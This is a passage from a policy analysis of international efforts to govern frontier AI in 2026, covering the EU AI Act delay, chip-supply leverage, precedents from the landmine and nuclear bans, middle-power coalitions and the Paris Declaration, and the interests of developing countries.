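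Days before enforcement began, the EU postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Companies had worried that the technical standards and guidelines they needed were not ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact. The amendments were also part of a wider campaign to simplify rules for business. American pressure may have played some part, since President Trump had threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on, and withhold chips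 from, countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the delay does not affect the duties on frontier models, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Europe is giving up on regulating American developers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks Europe should use the powers it has before trying to negotiate new ones. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while fines in the billions or prison sentences for executives would change their behaviour quickly.

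### Who could withhold chips?

American developers depend on a supply chain that runs mostly through allied countries and Taiwan.

| What chipmakers need | Main companies | Where | Ties to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced circuits | ASML | Netherlands | NATO ally; the machines contain American parts |
| Factories for advanced AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona | Buys American weapons for its defence |
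| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States | American troops in South Korea; Micron is American |
| Equipment and chemicals for coating silicon wafers | Tokyo Electron and others | Japan | American troops in Japan |

An embargo would hurt quickly because the stock of chips is growing fast. World AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year. If American developers got no new chips for a year, they would end it with roughly 30% of the compute they would otherwise have had. Each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead, so they would lose five or six months of progress. A ban on new ASML machines would take effect more slowly, since factories could keep using the ones they own.

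So far these governments have used their position to protect the American lead. The Netherlands has never licensed the export of ASML's most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it and Japan also restricted some older equipment, after American requests. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals. The group then had 24 signatories, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement, according to Tanner and colleagues. The group's declaration isn't binding, but members would find it awkward to cut off supplies to the United States, which runs the group.

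Countries that withheld chips or chipmaking machines to press for a worldwide limit on AI would also hurt themselves. The American government could refuse parts for ASML's machines, raise tariffs or reduce military help, and TSMC and SK Hynix would lose some of their largest customers. After trade talks with Canada collapsed in August 2026, the United States put a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*. Canada matched the tariffs to defend its own trade, but a Dutch or Korean government would have to explain to voters why they should suffer for a worldwide limit on AI.

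Threatening to cut off supplies can also weaken the supplier. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese companies. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, its consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and the chipmakers developed other sources. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The United States has more money than South Korea to replace its suppliers, and it is already paying companies to build chip factories at home.

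Supplier countries could more easily make a smaller demand, such as requiring companies to report where each advanced chip goes. These reports would help inspectors if the leaders ever agreed on a limit. American officials already want to track chips to keep them out of China, so they would have less reason to retaliate.

### Two bans that the great powers refused

States that want a limit can also agree to one without the leaders. In 1997 a group of governments led by Canada agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines, after negotiating outside the UN's consensus forum. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

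The landmine ban still seems to have changed the behavior of some countries that didn't join. The number of countries making the mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and legal trade in them almost stopped. American forces have hardly used them since 1991, and in 2014 President Obama promised not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. The treaty was not the only cause, because the United States had stopped exporting landmines in 1992, five years before the ban, though under pressure from some of the campaigners behind the treaty.

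The change did not last once the weapons became more useful. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States supplied some to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, then left the treaty.

The 2017 nuclear weapons ban has had much less effect on the states that refused it. At the UN, 122 states voted for the ban, which took effect in January 2021. None of the nuclear powers took part in the talks. Two months after the ban took effect, Britain dropped a plan to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling from 225 to 260. China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2017, to about 600. The ban may have influenced some investors, such as the Dutch pension fund ABP, which decided in 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons.

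Armed forces could give up landmines without losing much because they had other ways to defend a border, and photographs of injured children made the mines embarrassing to own. Nuclear powers believe their survival depends on the bomb, and leaders who expect AI to decide the balance of power will probably treat it more like the bomb than like landmines. But frontier AI developers are private companies that need investors, customers and skilled staff abroad, so a ban might affect them more than the nuclear ban affected the generals who control missiles.

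### The coalitions of 2026

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, popularised the idea of cooperation among "middle powers", countries with some influence but much less than the United States or China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) had already applied the idea to AI policy. It proposed a coalition that would put economic pressure on any country trying to build superintelligence, and grow until it could sway the superpowers.

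Governments have set up something much milder. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to work together on advanced technologies (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Two months later Finland agreed to explore joining. The alliance is meant to build up its members' own technology and has no rules for anyone else's.

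The attack on Hugging Face led to a larger effort. It began when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, messaged Carney asking for support, and Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on interviews by the *Wall Street Journal*. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the resulting text on 21 September, just before the leaders' speeches at the General Assembly. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it, including those of Germany, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

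The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds.

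Britain and France were not on the list, nor were the United States and China. France was preparing its own meeting at the Security Council. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did promise in his UN speech that Britain would lead efforts towards a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

Carney also proposed a board for "technology stability" that would help set rules. But when reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was leading these efforts, he talked about domestic laws and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). In November, after talking to Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Carney described a modest goal, saying countries should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents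 (NDTV, *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*).

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a second text in Paris, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This time Britain, France and Japan took part. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call signed, though some of the others may not have been at the meeting. The more important signatories were three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose government has rejected international controls. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

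The companies promised to install mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which the AI Act regulates only weakly. They also agreed to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. None of this limits how powerful a model may be, and nobody can punish a company that breaks its promises. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Still, a company that could stop a training run within minutes would find it easier to obey a later limit.

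Since then Britain and Norway have signed a bilateral statement on compute, AI security and governance. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to start negotiating a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. There are many overlapping groups, but none has a staff of inspectors or a draft treaty.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told GZERO Media that middle powers do not always agree with one another and have not found a way to combine their strengths. They also lack the coercive power of the United States and China. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought that they do best on narrow issues where they don't confront the great powers directly. Shared tests and incident reports are issues of this kind, but a limit on American and Chinese developers would confront both powers directly.

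### What developing countries want from a deal

A coalition of rich countries would leave out most UN members. The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the 2026 General Assembly, up from five in 2022. But many of these governments worry more about having no access to a powerful model than about the model itself. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the widening technological gap as a central concern of that meeting.

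A country with few data centres has little reason to support a cap on AI training unless it believes the catastrophic risks are real, and it could lose if a cap delayed better medical or farming tools. It may also suspect that a freeze would keep it dependent on foreign companies. A coalition that offered only restrictions would have trouble competing with American officials' offers of growth and Chinese officials' offers of access.

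The Montreal Protocol solved a similar problem by giving developing countries time and money. They got ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and a fund financed by rich countries has since spent billions of dollars helping them switch. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a comparable bargain for AI that pairs a common framework for testing frontier models with one for capacity and access. The September call also includes a little of this in its request that countries in all regions have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

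Developing countries would have good reason to ask for chips, computing time or money before they joined a treaty, because promises of access are easier to make than to keep. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of national leaders and technology executives to narrow the digital divide. It is modelled on a broadband commission from 2010. After 15 years of the earlier commission's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's people are still offline, according to Stokel-Walker.

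### Would more computing give Europe more influence?

European governments hope that building more of their own AI will strengthen their bargaining position. At a London event, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, argued that Europe already has what it needs, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen*. Germany's digital minister was less confident in December, saying Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers.

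In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private money, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission has since enlarged the gigafactory part of the plan. Ten such sites, with chips two and a half times as fast as an H100, would have about 15% of the world's AI compute at Stanford HAI's last count. But if the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the same ten sites would have just over 1% two years after that count. The EU has less than 5% now and would have to keep building to hold its share.

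The new centres would mostly run on American chips, which Washington could stop selling. They would still let European officials test frontier models on their own computers and give companies an alternative if an American developer left the market. That alternative would make a threat to exclude a developer more believable.

More investment could also make European governments less keen on limits by giving them more developers to protect. In late 2023, while negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the large models that underlie many AI products and asked for codes of conduct instead. France was home to Mistral, then a promising new developer, and Germany to Aleph Alpha.

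### Can outsiders change what refusal costs?

A limit among willing states is weak because frontier development can continue in the United States and China or move there from countries that join. Even members would struggle to give up the business. The United Arab Emirates, for example, signed the September call and hosts an enormous data-centre project built partly for OpenAI. If it accepted a cap on training, the companies could build their next site elsewhere. Many analysts therefore doubt that a global standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese support, according to reporter.gr.

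Supporters of a coalition can reply that it can influence the leaders without stopping them directly, by making it more expensive to refuse its rules or cheaper to join. Suppose a developer expects to earn €10 billion from the coalition's markets. To keep that income, it would accept a testing rule that cost it €1 billion, but it would leave if a cap on training cost it €15 billion worldwide. A coalition can therefore use market access much more effectively to spread safety standards than to impose limits.

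Standards can still make a later agreement easier. An American company that already tests its models for European regulators would lose little if the US government adopted the same tests, and it might want its domestic rivals to face them too. DuPont's support for international rules on CFCs came partly from a similar wish not to be regulated alone. Tomas Lamanauskas of the ITU expects AI rules to spread for now mainly through what he calls "national frameworks applied globally".

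In the earlier example, an equal agreement was worth 0.36 less to the leading state than a race. Middle powers are unlikely to be willing to impose trade sanctions large enough to close that gap by themselves, but concessions from China could close part of it. If those concessions were worth 0.2, outside pressure worth a little over 0.16 would be enough to make the leading state prefer the agreement.
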